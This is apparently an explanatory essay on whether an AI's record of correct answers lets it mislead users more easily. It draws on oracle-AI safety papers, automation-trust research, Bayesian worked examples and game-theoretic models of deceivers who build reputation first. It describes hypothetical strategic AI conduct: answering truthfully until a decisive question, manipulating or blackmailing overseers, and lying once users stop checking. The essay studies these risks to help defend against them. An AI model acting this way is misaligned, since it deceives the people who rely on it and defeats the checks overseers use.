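# Does an AI's Record of Correct Answers Make Its Misleading Answers Harder to Resist?

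## The question and the terms it needs

When an AI system answers most questions correctly, people have good reason to believe its next answer. If that answer is false, they may accept it without checking because the earlier ones were right. Whether this happens, and how strong the effect is, matters to anyone who takes advice from such a system and to researchers who fear that a capable one might someday deliberately mislead its users. The evidence comes from probability theory, decades of experiments with automated equipment, newer experiments with chatbots, and the history of human deception.

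Fraud often relies on a different kind of belief. *Impersonation scams*, an advice page from the British anti-fraud campaign Take Five, describes the case of Roy, whose caller claimed to work for his bank and warned him that his money was at risk. Roy immediately moved it to a "safe account" that belonged to the criminal. The caller relied on the bank's reputation, having none of his own, and a call to the bank would have exposed him. Take Five therefore tells people to hang up and ring back on a number they know to be correct. Since September 2021, customers have also been able to reach their own bank directly by dialling 159. Stop Scams UK's *159 passes one million calls* reports that the service covers 99.2% of the country's current accounts and takes more than 1,600 calls a day.

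Now suppose the advice comes from an AI system that has answered two hundred questions, and that the person looked up every answer and found it right. Calling the maker would only confirm that the system is genuine, and rechecking the two hundred answers would only raise the person's confidence. This kind of belief is *earned credibility*. It rests on the source's *record*, meaning its past answers and what the reader has learned about whether they were right. Con artists can stage a record, for instance by paying out small winnings before the large loss, but a source that answers accurately doesn't need to.

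An AI that misleads despite a record of correct answers is more like a dishonest bank employee than an impostor. A customer who dialled 159 would reach the bank, and the bank would confirm that the employee works there. To catch him, the customer would have to check the instruction itself, which is usually harder than checking his standing. It is harder still with an expert source, since people mostly ask experts questions they cannot easily answer themselves.

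### The oracle proposal

AI safety writers came to this problem early because some of them had proposed building an AI that could only answer questions, which they call an *oracle*. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) describes this as a form of boxing, in which the builders confine the system so that it can affect the outside world only through answers given over a single output channel. A system far more intelligent than any person could do harm directly if it controlled machinery, money or networks. An oracle is appealing because it can influence the world only through its user, as *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017) explains.

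Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom concluded in *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012) that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be dangerous. Much of the danger was that it could manipulate people. In a passage quoted in *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI*, they warned that an oracle could play on "rivalries, institutional weaknesses and ethical dilemmas" more skilfully than any human could. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* draws on the same work to list methods an oracle might use: feigning benevolence, bribing or blackmailing the people in charge of it, or giving answers whose effects lead by small steps to its own release. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) concludes from the 2012 paper that isolation offers little guarantee if the system's aims conflict with its users'.

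*Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* mentions restrictions that could reduce the danger. One is limiting the oracle to "yes" or "no" so that it can't persuade through eloquence, but a reader who has found it right two hundred times will accept a bare "yes". Another is resetting the oracle after each question so that it can't pursue a long scheme of manipulation across many answers, but the reader will still remember its record. So neither measure does much about the credibility the oracle has earned, though both may reduce other kinds of manipulation.

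The *counterfactual oracle*, a design in *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles*, is meant to remove an AI's motive to mislead. It is certain to have shut down before anyone reads its answer, so it gains nothing from how the reader responds. If the design works as intended, a reader only has to worry about honest mistakes.

The proposal is still current. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* points to the "Scientist AI" of Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, which would not act as an agent and would combine a model that generates theories to explain data and a question-answering machine. Everyday AI assistants are not oracles in the strict sense, since many can also browse the web or run programs. But a person who asks one a question and reads the reply is in much the same position as an oracle's user.

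The early papers could not explain the psychology involved. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* concedes that it is unclear how easily answers alone can manipulate people. It works from the most difficult case, arguing that a solution there would also cover easier ones. This is a sensible way to design a safe system, but it leaves open how difficult the ordinary case is.

### Trust, reliance and two kinds of error

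Most of the terms come from research on automation, where operators must decide how far to believe a machine. Lee and See's review *Trust in automation* (2004), which many later studies build on, defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. When the agent answers questions, *trust* is the reader's expectation that the next answer will be right and offered in good faith. *Reliance* is the reader's use of the answer, which researchers measure by whether the reader adopts it.

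Trust and reliance can differ. In Lee and See's account, beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. An operator may trust an automatic controller but not have time to turn it on. A reader may half doubt an answer but adopt it anyway because looking it up would take an hour. An experiment that records only which answers people adopted therefore cannot establish how much they trusted the source, and a questionnaire about trust is a poor guide to what they would have done.

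*Calibration* is the match between how much a reader trusts a source and how often the source is right. Lee and See call the mismatch overtrust when trust exceeds a machine's capability and distrust when it falls short. They also define resolution, which is how precisely trust follows differences in capability. When resolution is poor, large changes in a machine's capability barely change its users' trust.

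*Over-reliance* can mean adopting an answer that is wrong or adopting one that the evidence does not warrant, and an answer can fit the first meaning without fitting the second. If an oracle is right on 98 questions in 100 and a reader would be right on 70 unaided, the reader who adopts every answer makes 2 mistakes instead of 30. Those 2 count as over-reliance in the first sense, but adopting every answer was a sound policy, and a reader who second-guessed the oracle would do worse unless they could tell which answers were wrong. So an experiment that finds people adopted a reliable machine's rare error does not by itself show that they reasoned badly.

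Much depends on what the reader has been able to learn about the AI's accuracy. *Ground-truth feedback* means being told the correct answer after deciding. An experimenter can provide it after every question, but outside the laboratory it often arrives late or never. A person may then feel that a source has been reliable for months when they know only that nothing has visibly gone wrong.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to favour a machine's output over contrary information or one's own checking. *Complacency* is reduced monitoring of a machine that has worked well so far. They overlap, but a complacent operator may never see the contrary information, while a person showing automation bias can see it and still go with the machine. Complacency in this sense is a behaviour, and a questionnaire about general attitudes may not predict it. Lee and See cite an experiment by Singh, Molloy and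 Parasuraman (1993) in which people who scored high on a complacency scale caught 53.4% of the automation's failures when its reliability stayed constant, while the comparison group caught 18.7%.

Psychologists sort the resulting mistakes into two classes. An error of *commission* is acting on wrong advice, as when a reader takes two medicines together because an oracle wrongly said the combination was safe. An error of *omission* is missing something the machine did not flag. Lee and See describe the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose automated navigation system malfunctioned. The crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Similarly, someone who asks an oracle for the risks in a contract and receives a list of four may never look for a fifth. Errors of omission are harder to guard against because the reader has no false sentence to check.

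### Three routes from a good record to a bad answer

An AI's record of correct answers makes a misleading answer harder to resist if readers adopt the same false answer more often from a source with a good record than from one with a poor record or none. At least three mechanisms could produce that difference, and they have different implications for what to do about it.

*Reasonable belief.* A source that has often been right is, other things being equal, more likely to be right again, so a reader who gave its answers no more weight than a stranger's would be ignoring useful information. If one of those answers turns out to be false, the reader was still reasonable to believe it. Advice to be more sceptical would lead them to reject many true answers for each false one they avoided. The next section works out how much belief a run of correct answers can justify. Models of a liar who first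 tells the truth show how that amount changes when the source has a motive to mislead, and experiments on taking advice then test whether people give a record about the weight it deserves.

*Reduced checking.* Looking things up takes time, and each check that finds nothing wrong makes the next one seem less worthwhile. Even a reader whose opinion of the source has not changed may stop opening the reference book that would have exposed a false answer. The effect can also reinforce itself. Errors that nobody looks for do not count against the record, so it may stay clean partly because people have stopped checking. Experiments on how closely people check a reliable machine test this effect most directly, and observation of deployed AI systems tests it among people doing their ordinary work.

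*Spread from one subject to another.* Lee and See use the term functional specificity for how closely a person's trust follows the separate abilities of a system. A person whose trust has low specificity has a single opinion of the whole system, like a reader who verifies an oracle's answers in chemistry and then believes it just as firmly about a contract. That may or may not be a mistake, depending on whether the same ability serves both subjects. Lee and See also report that people's general trust and their trust in specific others do not seem reliably related. This is a reason not to assume that trust spreads, but only a weak one, because the finding is not about trust moving from one subject to another. Spread would be the most convenient route for a deceptive answerer, which could tell the truth on subjects where it loses nothing by doing so. The advice experiments are the best place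 to look for spread, since a researcher can establish a record on one kind of question and then ask another.

Researchers cannot separate these mechanisms just by counting how many people adopted the false answer. If the record still raises adoption when people have no way to check the answer, reduced checking cannot be the explanation. If the record and the false answer concern different subjects that require no shared skill, reasonable belief can explain much less of the effect. Experiments in which an AI adviser with a good record gives a false answer come closest to measuring the whole effect, but they often do not separate the mechanisms.

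### Honest error and deliberate misleading

When an honest AI gives a wrong answer, it has made a mistake. An AI misleads on purpose when it chooses an answer for its effect on the reader rather than for its accuracy. This definition does not require the AI to have feelings or a conscious plan.

One difference is which questions get the bad answers. In the example of 98 right answers in 100, the reader's two mistakes did little harm because they fell on questions of ordinary importance. The *decisive question* is the one on which a deceptive answerer would choose to mislead after answering others correctly, a pattern that AI safety writers call a treacherous turn. An accuracy of 98% measures how often such a source is wrong, not how much harm its wrong answers do. Trust with low temporal specificity, in Lee and See's sense, reflects only a system's long-run capability, so a reader with such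 trust would still rely on the old average after the system's conduct suddenly changed.

A record of correct answers is also better evidence of an AI's ability than of its motives. Lee and See describe three bases for trusting an automated system: its performance, its process (how it works) and its purpose (why its designers built it). They treat whether the source has a motive to lie, an old question in research on persuasion, as part of purpose. Past answers are direct evidence about performance. People can infer process from performance, and purpose from process, but each inference adds uncertainty. The inference to purpose fails in the case that worries AI safety writers, where an oracle answers correctly while it waits to mislead on a decisive question. Such an oracle has the ability its record suggests but not the good faith.

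A misleading answer can also be true. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* raises the problem of performativity, in which an oracle's advice changes the outcome it was about. A forecast that a bank will fail can start the run that makes it fail. An answerer that chose the forecast in order to cause the run would have manipulated its readers, but anyone who checked its record afterwards would find the forecast correct.

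Most of the experimental evidence concerns honest error, or what looks like honest error to the participant. Researchers build an aid that is right at a set rate, let people use it, and observe what they do when it fails. The aid's errors are not strategically timed, and it does not argue with participants who disagree. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) differs. In its first experiment, the researchers instructed a language model to persuade each participant of a set answer, whether or not it was correct, and allowed it to lie. They also told it to build rapport, respond to the participant's particular doubts and never change its answer. Each side took at least two turns, in a conversation of up to five minutes with messages of no more than 300 characters.

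That is deliberate misleading, and it is closer to the worry in the oracle literature than a faulty alarm is. Two features limit what the study can show about earned credibility. According to the instructions, participants had signed a waiver acknowledging that they might be deceived, which users of a real assistant are not warned about. The question in the title also concerns an assistant that is consistently wrong, so any trust it won would have come from its manner and arguments. A test of the oracle worry needs an adviser that has been right many times and then sets out to mislead.

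## What a run of correct answers proves about the next one

In *Experts*, the philosopher Goldman (2001) asked how a novice who cannot judge the answers directly could reasonably choose between two experts who disagree. He listed five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials and ratings, signs of interest or bias, and the experts' track records. He thought track records might be the best evidence.

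Goldman argues that novices can sometimes check an expert's track record without having the expert's knowledge, because a question they cannot answer at one time may be one they can answer later. In 2000 only a specialist could say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone in the street there that day will know. Similarly, a car owner who has no idea what is wrong with the engine can see that it runs after the mechanic's repair. If someone keeps giving answers that novices cannot assess at the time but can confirm later, novices may infer that this person has knowledge or methods that they lack.

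Goldman adds that luck is a poor explanation when a question has many possible answers, as when a doctor picks one medicine out of tens of thousands. A single correct "yes" or "no" proves much less. Someone who answers by tossing a coin will get ten in a row right about once in a thousand tries. An oracle restricted to "yes" or "no" would therefore need more correct answers to rule out luck, though two hundred verified ones would still be ample.

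Goldman concedes that novices only occasionally know an expert's track record, and that a juror cannot leave the courtroom to research the expert witnesses. Huang, in *Track Records*, notes that only a fraction of a scientist's beliefs is ever published, and that a layperson could not tell whether most of them are true anyway. Records can also be unfair. A top scientist who takes on only the hardest questions may have a worse record than a weaker one, and an expert who speaks publicly only on controversial points gives a skewed sample.

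The user of an AI system can keep every answer it gives but still has to grade them. Grading is easy for a sum but hard for an assessment of a job applicant, because a rejected applicant never gets the chance to do the job well or badly. It gets harder as systems improve. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* that if AI comes to outperform human knowledge in some area, evaluators will no longer be able to judge whether an answer is accurate, and will have to judge the reasoning behind it by its plausibility, testability and consistency.

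Goldman lists interests and biases separately from track records. If two people contradict each other and only one has a reason to lie, that one is less credible, however able. Bias can also distort sincere opinions. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. This may partly be because companies sponsored drugs they already expected to do well, but few readers would ignore the difference. *Living with Ignorance* similarly argues that when experts' interests do not fully match those of the people they advise, deception is a possibility to take seriously, though the mismatch does not prove it. Marchal and colleagues likewise hold that a trustworthy source needs sincerity and honesty as well as competence.

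### A worked example

A simple calculation shows how differently a record of correct answers bears on competence and on good faith. Suppose a reader considers three possibilities for a new oracle. It may be honest and right 99% of the time (probability 0.60). It may be strategic, just as accurate on ordinary questions but misleading on the decisive one (0.10). Or it may be mediocre, right 70% of the time on everything (0.30). The reader then asks a hundred questions, verifies every answer and finds them all correct.

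Bayes' theorem gives the new probabilities. For any two possibilities,

new odds = old odds × (probability of the record under one ÷ probability of the record under the other).

An honest oracle would answer all hundred questions correctly with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. A mediocre one would do so with probability 0.70¹⁰⁰, about three chances in ten million billion, so a perfect run practically rules it out. A strategic oracle would produce a perfect run as often as an honest one, because none of the hundred questions was the decisive one. The likelihood ratio for those two is therefore exactly 1, and the odds between them stay at 6 to 1.

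| | Before any answers | After 10 correct | After 100 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 60% | 84.6% | 85.7% |
| Strategic | 10% | 14.1% | 14.3% |
| Mediocre | 30% | 1.3% | practically 0 |
| Expected error, ordinary question | 9.7% | 1.4% | 1% |
| Expected error, decisive question | 19.6% | 15.3% | 15.1% |

The expected error falls by nearly nine-tenths on an ordinary question but by less than a quarter on the decisive one, and all of that smaller improvement comes from ruling out incompetence. The reader is now more confident both that the oracle is honest and that it is strategic, because the probability that it was mediocre has shifted to those two possibilities. Most of the change comes within the first ten answers, and another thousand would not change the 6 to 1 odds between honest and strategic.

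The result depends heavily on the assumed starting figures. If the reader began by giving the strategic case one chance in a thousand, adjusting only the probability of the honest case to compensate, the expected error on the decisive question after the record would be about 1.1%, hardly higher than on any other question. So it matters a great deal how common strategic sources are, and the reader cannot learn that from the record. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, suggests that AI systems may have fewer conflicts of interest than human experts because they work without social or economic pressure. That would be a reason to give the strategic case a low starting probability. But the companies that build the systems do face such pressure, and the oracle literature is about aims that the system itself might have.

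The reader can shift the odds between honest and strategic only with evidence that is more likely to turn up in one case than in the other. Knowledge of how the builders trained the system might qualify, as might a design like the counterfactual oracle, which removes the motive to mislead. Suppose the reader finds evidence that is twenty times as likely if the oracle is honest. The odds that it is honest rise from 6:1 to 120:1, and the expected error on the decisive question drops from 15.1% to 1.8%. That evidence would reduce the error there more than any number of further correct answers. It may be hard to get. Marchal and colleagues warn that the reasoning current models display can be a plausible story for an answer they had already reached, so the system's explanation of its own reasoning, the obvious place to look, may not supply it.

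### When a careful reader checks

Checking an answer costs time or money. If a check is sure to reveal the truth, it is worth making when

probability of error × loss from acting on a wrong answer > cost of the check.

Checking an answer is worthwhile when the probability of error exceeds the cost of checking divided by the loss from a wrong answer. If a check costs $5 and a wrong answer would do $200 of damage, that threshold is 2.5%. Before the AI built its record, the expected error rate on an ordinary question was 9.7%, so the reader checked. Afterwards it is 1%, so the reader rightly stops checking.

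With a loss of 10,000, the threshold for checking is 0.05%. An expected error rate of 1% is twenty times that, so a careful reader still checks. Even if strategic sources did not exist, it would take a very long record to change this. An oracle with an error rate of exactly 0.05% would have about a 5% chance of answering 6,000 questions in a row correctly. To be 95% confident that the true rate was lower, a reader would therefore need about 6,000 correct answers in a row, all of them verified.

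The record therefore changes what a careful reader does only when the cost of checking an answer falls within a certain range. On a question that seems ordinary, the record leads the reader to stop checking if a check costs between 1% and 9.7% of the possible loss. A check that costs less is still worth making, while one that costs more wasn't worth making even without the record. On a question that the reader knows to be decisive, the range is narrower, from 15.1% to 19.6% of the loss.

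Readers seldom know which question is decisive. In the example with a loss of 200, they should keep checking if they think there is more than about an 11% chance that a strategic source would pick this question to mislead on, and accept the answer if they think the chance is lower. A careful reader should therefore accept an answer unchecked because of a good record only where the stakes look low, or where checking is impossible or takes a lot of time or money.

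The threshold depends on how much the reader thinks they could lose, which may be far less than the actual loss. A person who thinks a wrong answer would cost 200 when it would really cost 10,000 will accept an answer they should have checked. A strategic source would have good reason to wait for such a question.

Most real checks can also miss the error. If a check would catch only one error in five, the reader gets a fifth of the benefit for the same effort, and the threshold at a loss of 200 rises from 2.5% to 12.5%. That is above the 9.7% that the reader started with, so a careful reader wouldn't check ordinary answers even without the record, and the record makes no difference to them. People who consult an expert source may often be in this position. Experiments are needed to tell whether real people behave anything like this reader.

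### Where the arithmetic is too simple

The calculation treats the hundred answers as separate draws, like tosses of a weighted coin, but real answers come in clusters. An oracle that has learned a good chemistry textbook will get many chemistry questions right for a single reason. If the hundred questions fell into ten groups, with all the answers in a group right or wrong together, the record would count as only ten separate answers. That matters little in this example, because ten correct answers are nearly enough to rule out a source that is right only 70% of the time. It matters far more to a reader trying to establish an error rate of one in 2,000, since 6,000 clustered answers might count as only a few hundred separate ones.

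Dependence between sources can also make a check less useful. Goldman shows that a second opinion adds weight only if the second person is more likely to agree with the first when the first is right than when the first is wrong. Someone who agrees with the first 80% of the time in either case adds nothing. By the same reasoning, a reader learns very little by checking an oracle's answer against a website that copied it or another model with the same blind spots.

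Huang describes a simulation in which this kind of dependence does harm even though everyone's record is public and perfectly graded. Simulated scientists estimate how often a coin lands heads, choosing among six possible values. Each tosses the coin once per round and is scored on how well they predicted the toss. In one version, the scientists can see who has the best record but form their beliefs only from their own tosses. In the other, they also average in the beliefs of the top scorers. The second community becomes less accurate and worse at recognising its most accurate members, because it settles too early on the opinions of a few. The model concerns a community of inquirers with noisy judgement, and a single reader who checks answers against the facts avoids the problem. It would be more relevant if most available reference material came to depend on the same AI.

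A more serious difficulty is that the decisive question may differ in kind from the questions on which the source earned its record. By Goldman's own account, novices can verify only answers within their reach, and an oracle may not do as well on the rest. Suppose half of the 30% that the reader gave to mediocrity belongs instead to an honest oracle that is right 99% of the time on questions the reader can check and 70% of the time on others. A hundred correct answers do not help the reader tell this oracle from a good one. Its probability rises from 15% to 17.6%, and the expected error on an ordinary uncheckable question falls only from 9.7% to 6.1%. With a loss of 200, the careful reader should still want to check such answers.

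Refusing to trust any answer one cannot verify would throw away a great deal of knowledge on ordinary questions, where a reader who is right 70% of the time unaided does far worse than the oracle. Even on the decisive question, believing the oracle cuts that reader's chance of error from 30% to 15.1%. These figures understate the danger of believing the oracle, because a deceiver would choose the most harmful false answer, whereas the reader's own mistakes fall more or less at random. If a deliberately misleading answer does several times as much harm as an honest mistake, refusing to believe the oracle on the decisive question could be the better policy, but that would not justify refusing on the others.

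### Deferring to an AI as one defers to an expert

Philosophers have recently asked whether AI systems deserve the deference laypeople give experts. The case for deferring is often a *track-record argument*, which Lange sets out before criticising it. According to this argument, if a source reliably outperforms you, you are most likely to reach true beliefs by replacing your own reasons with its verdict, because mixing in your own judgement is likely to make the result worse. This is *preemptionism*, a view Linda Zagzebski and others defend for human authorities.

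Lange thinks this approach goes wrong for AI in particular. A human expert may hesitate or visibly contradict a professional norm, but an AI gives few such signs of trouble. Its statistical success may also lead users to assume it has already considered whatever they know. Lange therefore proposes that users treat an AI's output as one strong reason among their others. They would defer by default to a system that has proved superior, unless the question lies outside the domain where it has been reliable, evidence points to bias or recurring errors, a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or they know something the system probably did not consider. Lange expects few current systems to qualify for this default, though some narrow medical-imaging tools come close.

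Robertson (2025), in *AI, Trust and Reliability*, defends Baron's claim that past performance can justify trusting an AI whose inner workings people cannot follow, against Fan's objection that this opacity rules out such trust. The worked example supports Baron on competence, because the arithmetic didn't require knowing how the oracle reached its answers. But opacity makes it harder to find evidence that would distinguish an honest oracle from a strategic one.

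*The epistemic cost of opacity* argues that a doctor who relies on a black-box system when the stakes are high may form a true belief and still lack knowledge, because the belief could easily have been false despite the evidence that the system is reliable. This is similar to the checking rule, which requires more for a possible loss of 10,000 than for one of 200. The two differ when no check is available, because the doctor may then be right to act on the answer without being able to say that they know it.

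The comparison with human experts is disputed. Boisseau (2026), in *Expertise, opacity, and trust in AI systems*, denies that AI and human experts are opaque in similar enough ways to justify the same blind trust. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, reply that the analogy was never meant to show that an AI is an expert, only that it can be a source of authority and trust. *Experts or Authorities?* also denies that AI systems are experts, arguing that expertise requires understanding, and would reserve the title for a person and a system working together. For someone deciding whether to believe an answer, this dispute matters less than it may seem, because Bayes' theorem lets a track record count as evidence whether or not the source is an expert.

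Good faith is a separate question from accuracy, which even a thermometer can have. In *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, Koskinen argues that trust in the full sense is possible only towards agents who can take responsibility for what they do. Since AI systems cannot, she concludes that scientists can only rely on them, and do so blindly. *Of Opaque Oracles* replies that scientists can depend on a system such as AlphaFold2, a neural network that predicts the shapes of proteins, without trusting it. That seems right for AlphaFold2, whose users have no particular reason to suspect that it gives accurate structures so that they will accept a false one later. But a system that cannot bear responsibility for its answers could still choose them for their effect on readers. A reader who gives that possibility a 10% chance still faces the 15.1%, whether the relationship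 is called trust or reliance.

Lange's four conditions would be little help to this reader. A strategic oracle has made no recurring errors, it can wait for a question well inside its proven domain, and the reader may know nothing that it overlooked. The remaining condition is disagreement from another reliable authority, which the reader can discover only by asking one. That check takes effort, and the oracle's record made it seem unnecessary.

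## Models of a liar who first tells the truth

The worked example assumed that the strategic oracle would answer every ordinary question correctly and mislead on the decisive one. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show when a liar would prefer to behave that way.

A reader has no reason to believe a source they know to be hostile. *Deceived while Rational* (Crawford, 2019) gives the standard argument for a sender and a receiver who want opposite things, where lying carries no penalty in itself. If the message contained useful information, the receiver would use it to do better and the sender would do worse, so the sender prefers to send noise. In every equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy, the message contains no useful information and the receiver ignores it.

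Crawford points out that deception between enemies often works anyway. In one of his examples, from the Chinese novel *Three Kingdoms*, General Kongming predicts that the fleeing Cao Cao will suspect a trick, so he lights campfires along the road where he is waiting in ambush. Cao Cao's suspicion leads him to take that road, and he walks into the ambush.

### A friend who may be an enemy

Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, studied a receiver who doesn't know whether the sender is a friend, who wants what the receiver wants, or an enemy, who wants the opposite. The receiver can learn this only from what the sender does, so a sender becomes credible by repeatedly giving accurate and valuable information. Sobel used this to explain how long-term partnerships survive without binding contracts, and to describe when a sender gains by exploiting a good reputation. Salonen and Wiberg (1987),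 in *Reputation Pays*, note that an enemy therefore has an incentive to behave like a friend to increase its future opportunities. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) describe what typically happens in such models: an adviser builds trust, then exploits it and thereby destroys it.

In an example with two questions, the first has a stake of 10 and the second a stake of 100. The reader gains the stake by adopting a true answer, loses it by adopting a false one, and gets nothing by ignoring the answer, so adopting an answer makes sense if it is at least 50% likely to be true. An enemy source gains the stake whenever the reader adopts a false answer, but values a gain on the second question at only 0.9 times the same gain on the first. If the first answer is a lie, the reader finds out before the second question and never believes the source again.

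An enemy who lies on the first question gets 10 and nothing afterwards. One who tells the truth on the first and lies on the second gets 0.9 × 100 = 90, provided the reader still follows the second answer. If the enemy also loses whatever the reader gains, it loses 10 by telling the truth first, so its total falls to 80, still far more than the 10 it gets by lying first.

By the same calculation, if every question before the large one has a stake of 10, an enemy does better to keep telling the truth as long as the large one is no more than 21 questions away. With a discount factor of 0.99 instead of 0.9, the limit is 229 questions. In the two-question case, telling the truth is the better choice even if the large question is uncertain, as long as the chance that it will come is above one in nine.

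If the reader starts out at least 50% sure that the source is a friend, an enemy can always answer the first question truthfully. The reader then learns nothing about the source's motives from that answer, as in the worked example.

A more suspicious reader learns more from the record. Suppose the reader thinks the source has only a 30% chance of being a friend. If enemies always told the truth on the first question, a true answer would leave that belief at 30%, the reader would ignore the second answer, and an enemy would do better to lie at once and take the 10. If enemies always lied on the first question, a true answer would prove friendship, and an enemy would do better to tell the truth and collect the 90 on the second. In equilibrium, enemies tell the truth on the first question three times in seven, so a true answer raises the reader's belief from 30% to exactly 50%. The reader is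 then indifferent between following and ignoring the second answer, and follows it one time in nine. An enemy therefore does equally well by lying at once or waiting, since a ninth of 90 is 10.

A truthful record can be evidence of good faith, but only when readers are wary enough that some liars give up early and expose themselves. When readers are trusting from the start, no liar has a reason to drop out, so readers can't infer motive from the record.

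Salonen and Wiberg analyze a longer game, adapted from the economists Kreps and Wilson. A board must fill a post in each of five periods. A dull candidate is worth 0.5 to the board for certain. An effective one is worth 1 if he follows the board's policy and 0 if he follows the opposite policy, and the board thinks there is a one in three chance that he shares its aims. For a single period, the board would choose the dull candidate. With five periods, it appoints the effective one, because even a candidate who opposes its aims will follow its policy for the first three periods to keep the post. In the fourth he follows it half the time, and in the fifth he follows his own. This earns him 10 units over the five periods, compared with 7 if he had followed his own policy from the beginning.

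The result depends heavily on the number of periods. With five still to come, the board will appoint the effective candidate if it sees slightly more than a 3% chance that he is on its side, and that threshold doubles with each period that passes. The board gets about 4.2 units on average, compared with 2.5 from the dull candidate, even though it expects the betrayal and is at best indifferent between the two by the last period.

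### When honest sources also make mistakes

In these games a single false report exposes the liar, because a friend never makes one. Real sources also make honest mistakes, and Benabou and Laroque's *Using Privileged Information To Manipulate Markets* extends Sobel's model to cover them. Its senders, such as company insiders or market gurus, have private but imperfect information about an asset, and their announcements move its price. Since honest announcements sometimes turn out wrong too, the public has trouble learning which senders are dishonest. An opportunist can then manipulate prices repeatedly without the public ever fully finding out.

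A liar can regain a reader's trust by giving correct answers after a lie. Suppose a reader is 80% sure that a source is honest, and believes that an honest source would be wrong 10% of the time and an opportunist 30% of the time. One false answer reduces the reader's confidence to 57%. Five correct answers in a row then raise it back above 80%, so the source can lie again to a reader who trusts it at least as much as before the first lie. If the reader believed that honest sources were wrong only 1% of the time, the same false answer would cut the reader's confidence to 12%, and if the reader believed they were never wrong, to zero.

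When everyone knows that an AI occasionally makes things up, a lie can pass as a mistake. This is harder when the AI is more accurate. But that only helps if somebody discovers that the answer was false, and accuracy also leads people to stop checking.

Crawford describes the case of Henry Blodget, an analyst at Merrill Lynch. According to the American securities regulator's complaint, Blodget kept a favourable public rating on the marketing firm LifeMinders while its share price fell from $22.69 to between $3 and $5. Merrill Lynch had been seeking LifeMinders' business. Blodget's failed forecast could have passed for the optimism of the time, but he had written about the shares with contempt in a private email to colleagues. He received a lifetime ban from the industry and a fine of millions of dollars. The email was the kind of evidence the worked example called for, because it was far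 more likely to exist if Blodget was insincere than if he was honestly mistaken.

In the journal version, *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (1992), Benabou and Laroque conclude that it may be necessary to restrict trading by insiders when nobody can easily verify truthfulness. Such restrictions remove the profit from a false announcement instead of relying on the public to detect it. The counterfactual oracle is similarly supposed to remove an AI's reason to mislead.

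### When the reader can check

In the models so far, the reader learns whether earlier answers were true without giving anything up. In *Mutual Reputation and Trust in a Repeated Sender–Receiver Game* (Lukyanov, 2025), the receiver must give up some payoff to find out. In each period the sender secretly chooses between telling the truth and deceiving, while the receiver openly chooses between trusting and checking. A check always reveals the truth, and in the basic version a detected lie ends the relationship. The receiver doesn't know whether the sender is a type that always tells the truth, and the sender doesn't know whether the receiver is a type that always checks.

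In the equilibrium that Lukyanov describes, the receiver checks when their belief in the sender's honesty is low, and the sender deceives only when it expects little checking. As checks keep finding nothing wrong, the receiver's belief in the sender's honesty rises and they check less. This is a sensible response to a good record, but it is also when a strategic sender would begin to lie. Trusting has another drawback, because the sender can see whether the receiver checks. The first time the receiver accepts an answer unchecked, the sender learns that the receiver doesn't always check.

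Accepting an answer unchecked also doesn't change the receiver's belief in the sender's honesty, because the receiver hasn't learned whether the answer was true. If a user verifies an oracle's first twenty answers and accepts the next thousand unchecked, only those twenty count as evidence of its honesty.

How much checking is enough to deter lies? In a simplified version of the model, Lukyanov assumes that a lie gains the sender an amount B, and that exposure costs it a relationship worth B in every later period. If the sender discounts the future by a factor δ, that relationship is worth B/(1 − δ) from the next period on. The sender is indifferent between lying and telling the truth when

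B = δ × (probability of a check) × B/(1 − δ),

which gives a probability of (1 − δ)/δ. For a discount factor of 0.9 this is 11%, and for 0.99 it is 1%. Patient senders are easier to deter because they have more to lose.

Those low figures depend on every question having the same stake, but the decisive question is by definition unusual. Suppose one question is worth K times as much as each later one, and the reader may check the answer before acting, so an exposed lie earns nothing. With a discount factor of 0.9, the sender lies unless the chance of a check is at least K/(K + 9).

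| Stake, compared with each later question | Chance of a check that deters a lie |
|---|---|
| The same | 10% |
| 10 times as large | 53% |
| 100 times as large | 92% |

Checking one answer in ten at random will therefore keep a strategic source honest on low-stakes questions but do almost nothing to stop it from lying on a question worth a hundred times more. A reader who can recognise the high-stakes questions should check nearly all of them and can leave most of the rest unchecked, but one who can't would have to check nearly every answer.

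The receiver stops checking sooner when checks cost more. In Lukyanov's simplified version, with a discount factor of 0.9 and checks that cut the chance of a lie in the next period from 100% to 50%, a receiver whose checks cost 2% of the stake stops checking once belief in honesty passes 60%. If checks cost 1%, the receiver continues until belief passes 80%. (One passage of the working paper states the opposite, but the formula and the introduction agree on this direction.) Making answers cheaper to verify would thus keep people checking for longer as a record grows.

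Lukyanov also shows that a period of compulsory checks after a lie can produce the same behaviour as permanently ending the relationship. Such checks are closer to what people do with a software tool they still need. The model assumes that the sender sees every check, which fits tax inspections better than chatbots, whose users can look things up without the chatbot knowing. In an extension of the model, hidden checks constrain the sender more, because an AI that doesn't know whether its users have stopped checking can't wait until they stop to mislead them.

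### When a good reputation is worth keeping

Some senders never use the trust they have earned to deceive. Fudenberg, Gao and Pei (2020), in *A Reputation for Honesty*, modeled a firm that deals with a long line of customers, each of whom buys once. Before each sale, the firm learns its current costs and announces whether it will provide high or low quality. The customer hears the announcement and knows whether the firm kept its word in the past. An honest firm always provides the quality it announced, while an opportunistic one may announce either quality and provide either.

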